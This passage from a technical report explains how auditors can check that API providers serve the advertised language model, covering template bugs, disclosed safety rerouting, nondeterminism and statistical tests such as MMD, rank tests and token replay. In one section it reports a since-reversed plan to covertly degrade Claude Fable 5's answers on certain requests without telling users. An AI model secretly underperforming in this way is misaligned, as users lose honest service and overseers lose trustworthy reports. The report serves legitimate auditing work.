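To find the cause, he applied the chat template himself, outside vLLM, and sent the finished string to a lower-level interface that does no formatting. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights were the same in both runs, so the fault had to be in how vLLM filled in the template. An outside auditor usually can't bypass parts of someone else's service this way, but can change the reference implementation one part at a time and check which change reproduces the provider's odd answers.

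Moonshot fixed the main fault by editing a configuration file in the model's public repository, but did not change the model's name. A host that had downloaded the model before the edit and an auditor who downloaded it afterwards would both have had "Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905" with identical weights, but the two copies would have behaved very differently under the same version of vLLM. The engineer's advice to users therefore names the exact commit (the identifier of a saved revision) after which the template works. A specification should also name the exact commit.

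Responsibility for the parser problem is harder to assign. Each Kimi K2 tool call should carry a label such as "functions.search:2". If a customer's conversation contains calls from another system, labelled "search:0", the model tends to copy that format, and vLLM's parser failed on the resulting calls. Moonshot's API rewrites such labels, and Moonshot recommends that both hosts and users do the same. But a host that leaves customers' messages unchanged hasn't broken a promise unless the specification makes the host responsible for rewriting the labels.

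Even after the repairs, only 76% of the tool calls passed the format check, while Moonshot's API had no format errors. A host with that record would meet the claim "the published Kimi K2 weights, run in vLLM" but not the claim "a service equivalent to Moonshot's API". Before the test begins, the auditor has to decide which of the two the host advertised, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the claim that makes the result interesting.

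### When another model is allowed to answer

Some providers now reserve the right to switch models on some requests for safety reasons. They use classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, to flag risky requests and pass them to a less capable model. An audit that ignores this policy would report substitutions that the provider had disclosed.

OpenAI introduced such a rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that look like high-risk hacking go to GPT-5.2 instead. The company expected this to affect a very small part of traffic, and the API's request logs show which model responded. OpenAI added notices to its products more slowly, starting with a test version of the command-line tool. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it holds the answer while an extra check runs, and the user may choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable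 model. OpenAI promises not to "silently switch models through this control". That promise covers only this control, so a customer who wants a general one would have to ask for it.

Anthropic's rules are more detailed. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, explains that the two products have the same weights but different safeguards, so the weights alone don't specify either product. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers and the user is notified. Through the API, the customer receives a refusal unless they have opted in to a fallback, so the same question can have different correct outcomes in the app and the API.

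The original version of this policy was much harder to audit. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card as first published. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal computation, rather than hand over to another model. This would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after researchers protested. The system card's changelog records the change on 11 June 2026, two days after the model's release.

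Anthropic had disclosed the hidden version in general terms, but no customer could tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Ordinary spot checks would have helped little. If flagged requests had been spread evenly across all customers, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of including at least one. Because the flagged requests were concentrated in a few organisations, a typical auditor's chance would have been lower.

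The visible rules also change over time and differ by topic, so a specification for such a service needs a date and a list of topics. At launch, Fable 5 passed flagged biology questions to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic later changed the fallback to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for biology and to Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking, while Opus 5 has no biology fallback. The classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so two customers who type the same sentence may get answers from different models.

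An auditor also has to save more than the text of the response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes three traces in an API response: the name of the model that answered, a marker where one model took over from another, and a usage record that lists each attempt. For about an hour after a fallback, later messages in the same conversation can go straight to the second model, and those responses carry no marker. If the service streams its answer and a classifier interrupts it partway, the opening message names the model the customer requested, although another one finishes the answer. The usage record shows the change in both cases.

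With these records, the auditor can sort answers by the model that gave them and compare each group with that model's reference. The auditor should also report the share of requests that were rerouted, since a disclosed exception for rare risky requests doesn't justify rerouting a tenth of ordinary ones, and outsiders can't inspect the classifier. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model through the API. Customers who need a firmer specification can name the permitted fallback models themselves or allow none.

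Auditors should also be careful about their own accounts, because OpenAI's extra checks for GPT-5.6 can temporarily apply to every request from an account that has sent many risky-looking ones. A test full of questions about viruses and software exploits may therefore measure a different service from the one ordinary customers receive.

### Why an honest rerun differs

Even if the specification is complete and the auditor follows it exactly, the answers will often differ because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,230 + 4 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every token.

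*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that the differences come mostly from changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Many engineers instead blame GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The programs that compute a model's answers, called kernels, generally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch, but that order changes with the batch's size. When a server is busy, each core can do a whole sum by itself. When it is quiet, there are fewer sums than cores, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts.

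This company did the experiment in which 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B gave 80 different outputs. The prompt was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Counting every difference after such a split as separate evidence against the provider would be a mistake.

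Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when the model looks back over 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might split the work into four parts of 250 on one occasion and into a different number of parts on another. The new kernel always splits it into pieces of 256, with a final piece of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers came out the same.

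Getting that result takes more computing time. On a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard vLLM and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. The company had done little to optimize its code, so the gap may shrink, but a 60% increase in computing time will matter to a provider with thin margins. The fix also works only if the hardware and software stay the same, because a different GPU or software version may add numbers in a different order. If a provider and an auditor had identical machines and batch-invariant kernels, the auditor could rerun a request once and look for an exact match, but most auditors don't know which machines the provider uses and don't own the same ones.

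Mixture-of-experts models can have a further source of variation. They consist partly of many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that if a popular expert has a limit on how many tokens it can take at once, other customers' requests can push a token to a different expert. That could alter the computation more than rounding does. But this variation isn't inevitable. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers all matched once the kernels were batch-invariant.

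### Setting a tolerance

Since honest answers differ, the auditor has to decide how much difference to accept. Karvonen and colleagues do this by measuring several set-ups they already trust. They ran three open models with vLLM on Nvidia's H200 GPUs, then repeated the runs on older A100 GPUs, with the model split across four GPUs, and with software from Hugging Face instead of vLLM. All of these set-ups do the same mathematics at 16 bits. An auditor can score the answers from each against the reference and set a threshold that only, say, 1% of honest batches exceed.

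The batches have to be as large as those in the real audit. If the token scores are independent, an average over 100 tokens varies ten times as widely as one over 10,000, so a threshold set for large batches would flag many honest providers if applied to small ones. Only unusually large divergence should count against a provider, since a host whose machines match the auditor's will diverge less than the average honest provider.

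It is less obvious which set-ups to trust. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues measured how far the chosen token's score fell below that of the token the reference would have picked:

| Set-up | Average gap | Gap exceeded by 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, four H200 GPUs | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| vLLM, one A100 GPU | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Hugging Face, one H200 GPU | 0.06 | 2.26 |
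| vLLM with an 8-bit cache | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| vLLM with 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The cache is the working memory in which a model keeps its results for earlier tokens, and storing it at 8 bits is one of the departures the team wanted to detect. A host can honestly use the Hugging Face software, but that software differed from vLLM more than the 8-bit cache did and, by these two measures, even more than the 4-bit copy did. A threshold on the average gap that lets Hugging Face pass would therefore let the 4-bit copy pass too, while a stricter threshold would flag an honest host for its choice of software.

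Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face out of their main comparison because they considered a difference as large as the cache's too big to ignore. They also say the decision belongs to the end user. That seems right, but the user should make it in the specification. Leaving out Hugging Face is fair if the host promised "16-bit weights in vLLM", but if it promised only "16-bit weights", the exclusion adds a condition the host never accepted.

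An auditor also can't assume that the answer for one model holds for another. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the Hugging Face software diverged no more than vLLM did on different GPUs. An auditor who calibrated on those two models would have set a threshold too tight for Qwen3-30B-A3B and falsely accused its honest hosts.

Trusting more set-ups also makes a test weaker. For the same model, the team's standard score did not detect a temperature of 1.1 when GPU types were mixed, although it did when the auditor's hardware matched the provider's. If a provider discloses its GPU model and serving software, auditors can therefore test it both more strictly and with less risk of a false alarm.

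Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method for everyday use. The auditor keeps one reference, makes a copy with a small change, such as an 8-bit cache, and accepts any provider that diverges from the reference no more than the copy does. This takes much less work than collecting every kind of honest set-up, and customers can understand a limit like "no worse than an 8-bit cache". But a provider can secretly use an 8-bit cache and pass. If a provider openly serves 8-bit weights, the honest set-ups should use 8-bit weights too.

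### Where the reference comes from

An auditor can get a reference by running the model, using the developer's API, or using another provider that has earned some trust.

Auditors have the most control when they run the model themselves. They choose every part of the specification, can save all the token probabilities, and don't have to trust any company's description of its service. The largest models require a lot of hardware (16 GPUs for Kimi K2), but an auditor can rent the GPUs once, generate answers to a fixed set of prompts, and save those answers. PyPI recommends using such a saved set to check a hosted reference periodically.

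A private copy can still be wrong. If the vLLM engineer had treated his first installation as the reference, Moonshot's API would have seemed to make six times too many tool calls. Before accusing anyone, an auditor should check that the copy reproduces the developer's published scores or a sample of answers from the official API. If it doesn't, the auditor should first look for faults in their own installation.

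An auditor needs no GPUs to use the developer's API, which usually has the correct template and parser. It is the natural reference when a host or reseller claims to offer the official service. But the API may contain unpublished parts, as Moonshot's does, and the developer can change it at any time. The auditor should query it on the same days as the provider under test, because an update to one could otherwise be mistaken for a fault in the other.

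A second provider is often the cheapest reference implementation. The token-difr package uses Fireworks by default because it hosts many open-weight models and returns probabilities for tokens the auditor supplies as well as those it generates. The auditor can submit another host's answer and learn how likely each token was. According to the package's documentation, 100 prompts with 200-token answers usually cost less than two cents.

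Fireworks might have a fault of its own. PyPI suggests testing it against the developer's API, for example Moonshot's for Kimi K2, or against answers from a local copy. Agreement with either is good evidence that Fireworks was running that model correctly at that time, but little evidence about another model or the same one three months later. Agreement between two ordinary hosts is weaker evidence, since both may run the same version of vLLM with the same bug.

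The second provider's precision also matters. In PyPI's example audit of Qwen3-235B, the listed Fireworks endpoint is 8-bit. If an 8-bit copy is the reference, a host running the original 16-bit weights may get a lower match rate than one that quantized them the same way as Fireworks, and the auditor would then penalise the better copy.

For an open-weight model, it is probably most sensible to use a hosted reference for frequent checks and a local copy to settle disputes. A small difference between two hosts is a reason to look closer. PyPI gives the example of one provider scoring 94% when others score 98%. An auditor should get the same result from a local copy that follows the host's stated specification before publishing the host's name.

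### Closed models

None of this gives outsiders a local copy of a closed model. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need the weights, so developers can apply the methods to their own closed models but customers can't. Customers then have only the developer's API as a reference for how the model should behave.

That is enough to check a reseller, because the official API can serve as the reference. An outsider can check the official API only against its own earlier answers or the same model on another platform. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, for example, was far more common on the company's own platform than on Amazon Bedrock. A careful comparison during the worst hour might have shown that the two services differed, but not which one was right. It would also have missed a fault that both platforms shared.

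Developers could reduce this dependence without publishing their weights. For each version of a model, they could release a dated set of prompts and answers, with token probabilities. Customers could later check whether the service still behaved as it did at release. They would have to trust that the original answers came from the model the developer had tested and described, and a provider could treat well-known prompts differently. The record would still make unannounced changes easier to prove.

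### Common samplers and published references

Karvonen and colleagues call on hosts of open-weight models to adopt a standard sampling algorithm and to let customers set the seed. At present, two honest hosts can use the same seed and probabilities and still choose different tokens. vLLM adds separate random noise to each token's score. Another common method draws one number between 0 and 1, then adds up the token probabilities in order until the sum exceeds it. If one token has a probability of 73% and the only alternative has 27%, both methods choose the first token 73% of the time. But if their random draws are unrelated, they disagree on about 39% of choices.

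This is why token-difr works only at temperature zero, where seeds don't matter, although most customers use higher temperatures. A common sampler would let auditors test ordinary requests in the same way. The burden on providers looks small, since the core code is typically a few dozen lines and rarely slows a service down, according to Karvonen and colleagues. A provider that prefers its own method could offer the standard one as an option, though customers who never select it would get less protection.

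Faster serving methods are a more serious obstacle. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. This can make a service two to three times faster without changing the probabilities of its answers, but it uses random draws differently from ordinary decoding. To replay such an answer, an auditor would also need the small model and a record of how the server chose each token. Karvonen and colleagues outlined a method for doing this but did not test it. Few hosts that compete on speed and price would be likely to adopt a standard that forbade speculative decoding.

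Stronger evidence supports the call for published reference implementations. The three compatibility faults that the vLLM engineer traced were all in the code around the model, and a common sampler would have fixed none of them. Developers could prevent many such faults by publishing, with each model, a few dozen sample conversations and the exact token numbers that the template and tokenizer should produce from them. Unlike the model's answers, these numbers don't depend on rounding, so a host could check for an exact match in seconds without a GPU. The engineer describes checking the token sequence as the only way to be certain about the subtlest formatting faults.

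Publishing a reference also gives a developer some power over competitors. If Moonshot declared its Enforcer part of the standard, every host without it would fail to meet the standard, including hosts whose customers never use tools. Developers should therefore separate what a host needs to run the model correctly from the extra features of their own service, and publish the code for both.

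## Comparing batches of answers with the reference

An auditor who sees only a service's text can learn very little from one answer. At ordinary temperatures, two copies of the same model rarely produce the same paragraph, and a cheaper model could have produced either version. But the auditor can collect a batch of answers from the service and another from the reference, then test whether both could plausibly have come from the same source.

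Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. The auditor chooses the false positive rate in advance, usually 5%. The test's power is the chance that it flags a service that differs from the reference. At that rate, a test with 5% power against some kind of substitution is useless for detecting it, because it flags honest services just as often.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) sets out the method that most later work builds on or disputes. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects, say, ten answers to each from the service and ten from the reference, with the same settings. The auditor then measures how similar any two answers are, using a function called a string kernel. The team's preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, or the same character if the service returns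 only text.

The auditor then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference batch) + (average similarity within the service's batch) − 2 · (average similarity between the two batches)

If both batches come from the same source, an answer resembles the other batch as much as its own, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "CAT" and "CAR", and the service answers with "DOG" and "DOT". The two answers within each batch match in two positions. Of the four comparisons between the batches, only "CAT" and "DOT" share a letter in the same position, so the average number of matches between batches is 0.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

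To find out whether 3.5 is large, the auditor runs a permutation test. The auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new batches, and computes the MMD again. If the service is honest, the original split is like any other random split. The four words can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The original split gives the highest value, 3.5, and the other two give −1 and −2.5. But an honest service would get the highest value one time in three by luck, so four words are too few to judge by. With ten answers on each side, there are 92,378 possible splits. The auditor flags the service if the original split gives a higher MMD than 95% of the random ones.

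Gao and colleagues tried this on five Llama and Mistral models, using 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. With ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against copies they had quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words).

That figure applies when the auditor can see tokens. Most services return only plain text, so the auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the character version of the test always caught a 4-bit copy but caught an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more than the false positive rate. It was much better at detecting a different model. It caught every substitute from outside the Llama family, and caught Llama 3.1 70B standing in for the 8B model 75% of the time.

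In the summer of 2024 the team audited 31 endpoints serving four Llama models at nine providers, and flagged 11 of the endpoints. The rule was fairly lenient, since an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights in at least half of ten repeated tests. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity failed on all four models and Amazon Bedrock on three of four. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Perplexity model's answers also varied less than the reference's. A lower temperature than the auditors requested would have that effect, but the team did not establish the cause.

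Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. The test was weak at detecting 8-bit copies, so a pass was poor evidence about precision. The paper discloses that Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI and states that the team did not share its results with any provider before publication. These services have had two years to change since then, so the audit is no guide to choosing a host today.

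### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A provider charges for every answer, while extra answers from a local reference take only computing time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* therefore asks the service each question once and the reference 100 times. Since the service never sees a repeated prompt, the questions can also look like ordinary traffic.

The auditor first gives every answer a score. For each token in the answer, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor records the rank of the token that actually appears. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so answers with many unlikely tokens score higher.

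The auditor then ranks the service's answer by score among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt, breaking ties at random. If 83 of them have lower scores, its rank is 0.83. An honest service's answer is another draw from the same model, so its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose an auditor sends ten prompts and all ten ranks fall in the upper half. If the service is honest, each rank has a one-in-two chance of falling there, so the chance that all ten do is (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024. If the auditor would have been equally suspicious of ten ranks in the lower half, the relevant chance is that of getting either result, which is twice as large, or one in 512.

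Counting halves would miss a service whose ranks all bunched around the middle. The published test therefore uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures how far the sorted ranks lie from evenly spaced ones:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_i is the *i*-th smallest rank. Ten ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 give a value of about 0.01, and ten spread evenly over the upper half give 0.84. An honest service's value exceeds roughly 0.46 only 5% of the time.

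To measure the test's power, the team sent some share of the requests to a quantized copy, varied that share from none to all, and averaged the power over the whole range. The rank test and the string-based MMD test each had 100 calls to the service:

| Substitute | Rank test, average power | MMD test, average power |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
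| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The rank test does somewhat better on 4-bit copies, but on the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma it does no better than flagging services at random. A hundred answers of at most 30 tokens don't provide enough evidence to detect such a slight change in the model's probabilities.

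Larger changes are much easier to detect. When the team added hidden instructions that encouraged the model to ignore its safety training, the test detected the change 86% to 90% of the time on average. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) within the first pass through 500 examples.

On live services, Llama 3.2 3B failed in 96% of repeated trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, compared with 9% for a genuine copy on another type of GPU. The string test flagged a Mistral endpoint run by Hugging Face in every trial, but the rank test flagged it in only 19%. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one position to the left, so almost none matched the reference. After the team put the space back, the string test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

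### Honest services with different settings

A hidden system prompt or an undocumented default can also make an honest service fail, and is harder to find than a missing space. *AgentProv* tested this with five small models, changing only the system prompt. The string test wrongly flagged 10 of 15 cases and the rank test 8 of 15. Three of the five models failed the string test even when the system prompt was just a single space.

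*KBF* reports something similar for larger commercial models. Across six set-ups with different prompts and temperatures, the string test wrongly flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials, compared with one of 16 in a plain retest. Both papers promote rival methods, but the direction of the result is not surprising, since a different system prompt changes the answers.

Calibrating the test on many honest set-ups, so that it flags only a service that falls outside all of them, reduces false alarms but may leave the test unable to detect a provider that substitutes another model on some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, generated answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each experiment and set the thresholds so that every configuration would usually pass. With 200 requests, its adapted versions of the string test and the rank test had no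 power against a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. Thresholds loose enough to allow a different temperature on all 200 answers were too loose to detect 20 answers from another model.

The paper's own test separates the two effects. It scores each answer by its surprise, the sum of −log *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the reference gave each token. It then finds the single temperature at which the batch's total surprise is about equal to its expected value under the reference. A different default setting shifts all the answers together, so this adjustment removes most of its effect. The auditor then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the expected value. An honest service should have few such answers, while a substitute model still produces some after the adjustment.

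On 26 endpoints that the team classed as honest, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. The team inferred honesty from documentation and a short check of settings, so it couldn't be certain which models those endpoints were running. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and request type. In one of the other three, the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B under default settings. The test never caught this at 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, though it caught the same substitute from another provider 69% of the time with 200.

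Long conversations create a related problem, because a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that references from fresh conversations led to false positives when honest models were tested deep in a long conversation. Its remedy is to send the official model the same history as the service, then rank the service's reply among the official model's replies.

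### Average and extreme loss

The Chinese company Tencent published Ventor-QTest in August 2026. Wu and colleagues designed it for auditors who have no local copy of the model but can get token probabilities from a trusted API. It gives one number for how far a service usually departs from the reference and another for its worst runs.

The usual departure is the average fidelity loss. The auditor sends 12 short prompts, each asking the model to choose one of two to four digits. The official API returns the probability of each digit. The service returns only its choice, so the auditor repeats each prompt 50 times and counts. The difference between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

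D = Σ q_i · ln(q_i / p_i)

where p_i is the reference's probability for digit *i* and q_i is the service's. If the reference chooses "1" 70% of the time and "2" 30% of the time, a service that splits evenly has a divergence of 0.09. A service that chooses "1" only 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.53. Fifty choices never match the probabilities exactly, so even an honest service would seem to diverge a little. The method subtracts the amount that chance alone would produce, and averages the results over the 12 prompts.

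To measure the extreme fidelity loss, the auditor has the service generate 500 tokens and uses the official API to measure how surprising each one was. The run's score is the absolute value of the average gap between actual and expected surprise. The auditor repeats this 20 times and looks at the highest scores. A high score means the run was unusually surprising or unusually predictable. A low score is less informative, because a service can generate tokens that differ from the reference's but are about as surprising on average.

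The team tested seven endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, including DeepSeek's own, and then ran two benchmarks on each. One benchmark, Terminal-Bench, has 89 tasks that a model carries out step by step on a computer's command line.

| Endpoint | Average loss | Extreme loss (95th percentile of 20 runs) | Terminal-Bench pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | 0.00 | 0.025 | 53.9% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 0.022 | 50.6% |
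| Ark | 0.16 | 0.026 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 0.017 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 0.048 | 58.4% |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 0.020 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 0.054 | 37.1% |

All six outside hosts differed from the official API in how they chose digits on 12 prompts, by more than chance could explain. The result doesn't identify a cause, which could be something a host discloses. DeepInfra, for example, openly serves an 8-bit version.

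The differences predicted quality poorly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all seven endpoints scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, and neither kind of loss tracked their accuracy. Aliyun had by far the largest average loss but came within about three points of the official API on Terminal-Bench.

Wu and colleagues draw attention to DigitalOcean, which had the largest extreme loss. Its Terminal-Bench pass rate fell from 82.6% on the shortest quarter of the tasks to 13.6% on the longest. They suggest that a long task gives a rare bad run more opportunities to ruin the result. It's a sensible idea, but this is thin evidence for it:

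- Pass rates on the five comparison endpoints also fell, from 76.5% to 28.2%, because longer tasks are harder. DigitalOcean's shortfall was largest in the second-shortest quarter.
- Of DigitalOcean's 56 failures, 47 were timeouts, which a slow server could cause while running exactly the right model.
- StreamLake had nearly as large an extreme loss and did better than the official API.

So the link rests on one endpoint out of seven, and the team did not run the probes and the benchmark at the same time. The paper calls the finding exploratory. Reporting the worst runs separately is still worthwhile, but 20 runs will usually miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that it will not appear in any of the 20.

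### Fingerprints of a model's identity

Many customers only want to know whether a reseller gave them the model they paid for or a cheaper one. For them, a test that reacts to every added system prompt is too sensitive. Fingerprinting suits them better if it relies on patterns in the model's answers that persist when settings change.

*KBF* uses facts at the edge of what a model knows. Most models get common facts right, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change between attempts. The useful questions fall between these extremes, where a model gives the same answer each time but other models often give a different one. A model might always give the same wrong height for a minor mountain, and that answer identifies it as well as the right one would.

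The auditor asks the official API to propose numerical facts of this kind, repeats each question under several settings, and keeps the questions whose answers stay stable. The official API then answers the remaining questions again to measure how often its answers differ from its earlier ones, which was 4.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor flags a reseller only if its answers differ from the official ones at a rate significantly above a cautious upper estimate of that figure. On the Opus questions, one platform passed with a rate of 4.3%, while another failed with 47.9%.

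In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a reseller and flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints. In September 2026 the team added 13 models, generated fresh questions and ran 28 more tests on genuine endpoints, again with no false positives. Even if all 44 tests were independent, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 7%. Each audit cost between $0.24 and $0.67 for the most expensive models, and preparing the questions cost roughly a dollar per model, paid once.

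The team then audited 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. Of seven platforms that sell Claude at two prices, five failed on the cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 and one on the more expensive version.

*AgentProv* compares which tool a model picks when several would do equally well, rather than the text it writes. For example, models differ in whether they prefer Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo for sending an email. The auditor presents 20 such choices 50 times each, shuffling the order of the tools, and compares the picks with the reference's using an MMD permutation test. The kernel is simpler than the one for text because it only checks whether two answers name the same tool.

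The method told the two models apart in all 630 pairings of 36 small open-weight models, and it never flagged a model compared with itself. In the experiment with changed system prompts, it had one false positive in 15.

Results on live services were harder to interpret. The team tested nine OpenRouter endpoints. The tool-choice test accepted seven of them, the rank test two and the string test one. Five of the nine endpoints reported more input tokens than the auditor counted, which suggests that the host had added a hidden prompt. The string test rejected all five, and the tool-choice test accepted four. That fits the theory that hidden prompts cause false positives in text-based tests, but nobody outside the hosting companies knows which models were running.

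The tool-choice test's tolerance means it can miss providers that mix models. A simulated provider passed the test while answering 60% of requests with GPT-5.4-mini and the rest with the advertised GPT-5.4. The knowledge test is better at detecting mixtures. With two rounds of questions, the share of requests a budget model had to answer for the test to detect 95% of providers was between 15% and 34%, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of similar quality, the share was between 22% and 55%.

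### Which test to use

The choice depends mainly on what the auditor has to compare against and how much is known about the service's settings.

| The auditor has | Suitable test | Calls to the service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers from a reference with the same prompt and settings | String test of Gao and colleagues | 200–250 per test; ten tests for a firm verdict | Flags honest hosts that add a prompt or change a setting |
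| The weights, a GPU and known settings | Rank-based uniformity test | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Same as above; close to blind to 8-bit copies |
| The weights and a GPU, but unknown settings | Temperature-aligned test of *API-TAIL* | 200, for under $0.16 and two to eight minutes of GPU time | Treats 8-bit copies as honest; can miss a close relative of the model |
| An official API that returns probabilities | Average fidelity loss of Wu and colleagues | 600 one-token answers, for about a third of a cent | Shows that something differs, but not whether it matters |
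| An official API that returns only text | Knowledge questions of *KBF* | About 100–700 questions, up to ten per request | Says little about precision |
| A service that returns tool calls | Tool choices of *AgentProv* | 500–1,000, for under $1 | Can miss substitution on half the requests |

For someone checking a reseller of a closed model, the knowledge questions are probably the best starting point, because they need only ordinary access to two APIs and have the best record on false positives. An auditor with a smaller budget could try *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from single-token answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of requests went to a substitute and identifies the most likely one. In *KBF*'s tests, however, that method wrongly flagged four of 16 genuine endpoints, so a positive result needs confirming by other means.

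For an open-weight model whose host discloses its system prompt and default settings, the rank test provides more evidence per paid request than the string test. If the host doesn't disclose them, the temperature-aligned test is the safer choice. An auditor who suspects that a host is secretly running 8-bit weights should replay the host's answers token by token rather than rely on any of the tests in the table.

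## Replaying answers token by token

Rounding can change one token of an honest answer and, as a result, all the text after it, so an auditor learns little from comparing two finished texts word for word. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a paper on auditing language model services, points out that the auditor needs a way to keep the reference aligned with the provider's answer.

To replay an answer, the auditor gives the reference implementation the prompt and the provider's finished answer as one input and reads off the logits at every position. From these, the auditor can work out which token the reference would have chosen at each point after exactly the same text. A split like the one over Feynman's birthplace usually counts as only one disagreement, because the reference scores the following tokens as continuations of the birthplace the provider gave.

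Replaying an answer is also typically three to five times as fast as generating it, because the whole answer already exists and the model can process all its tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of the method Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference".

### Scoring one token

vLLM picks the token with the highest ℓ_i + T · g_i, where g_i is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. This method is called Gumbel-Max sampling. An auditor who knows the sampling seed can regenerate the same noise. If the settings are also the same, the provider and the reference can choose different tokens only if their logits differ.

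The score for each token is the margin by which it loses to the reference's choice:

margin = min[ (ℓ_r + T · g_r) − (ℓ_c + T · g_c), Δ ]

All the logits come from the reference. *c* is the token the provider returned, *r* is the token the reference would have chosen, and Δ is a cap. If *c* and *r* are the same, the margin is zero.

Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1:

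| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Reference's logit | 2.15 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Reference's total | **2.25** | 2.20 | 0.30 |
| Provider's logit | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| Provider's total | 2.10 | **2.20** | 0.30 |

The provider picks the second token and the reference picks the first, so the margin is 2.25 − 2.20 = 0.05. The auditor can't see the provider's logits, but the small margin shows that the reference scored the two tokens almost equally. If the provider had returned the third token, the margin would have been 1.95, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

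A match is less informative than a mismatch. If the provider's first logit had been 2.12, its total would have been 2.22, and the provider would have picked the first token and scored zero even though its logits were slightly different. The method therefore needs many tokens to detect a subtle fault.

The margin is capped because it would otherwise be infinite for tokens that the reference's filters rule out. Karvonen and colleagues based the cap on the margins of tokens in honest answers. A cap that only one honest token in 1,000 exceeds worked well for detecting quantization, while a higher cap, which one in 100,000 exceeds, was better for detecting rare bugs. In their experiments, a well-chosen cap could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

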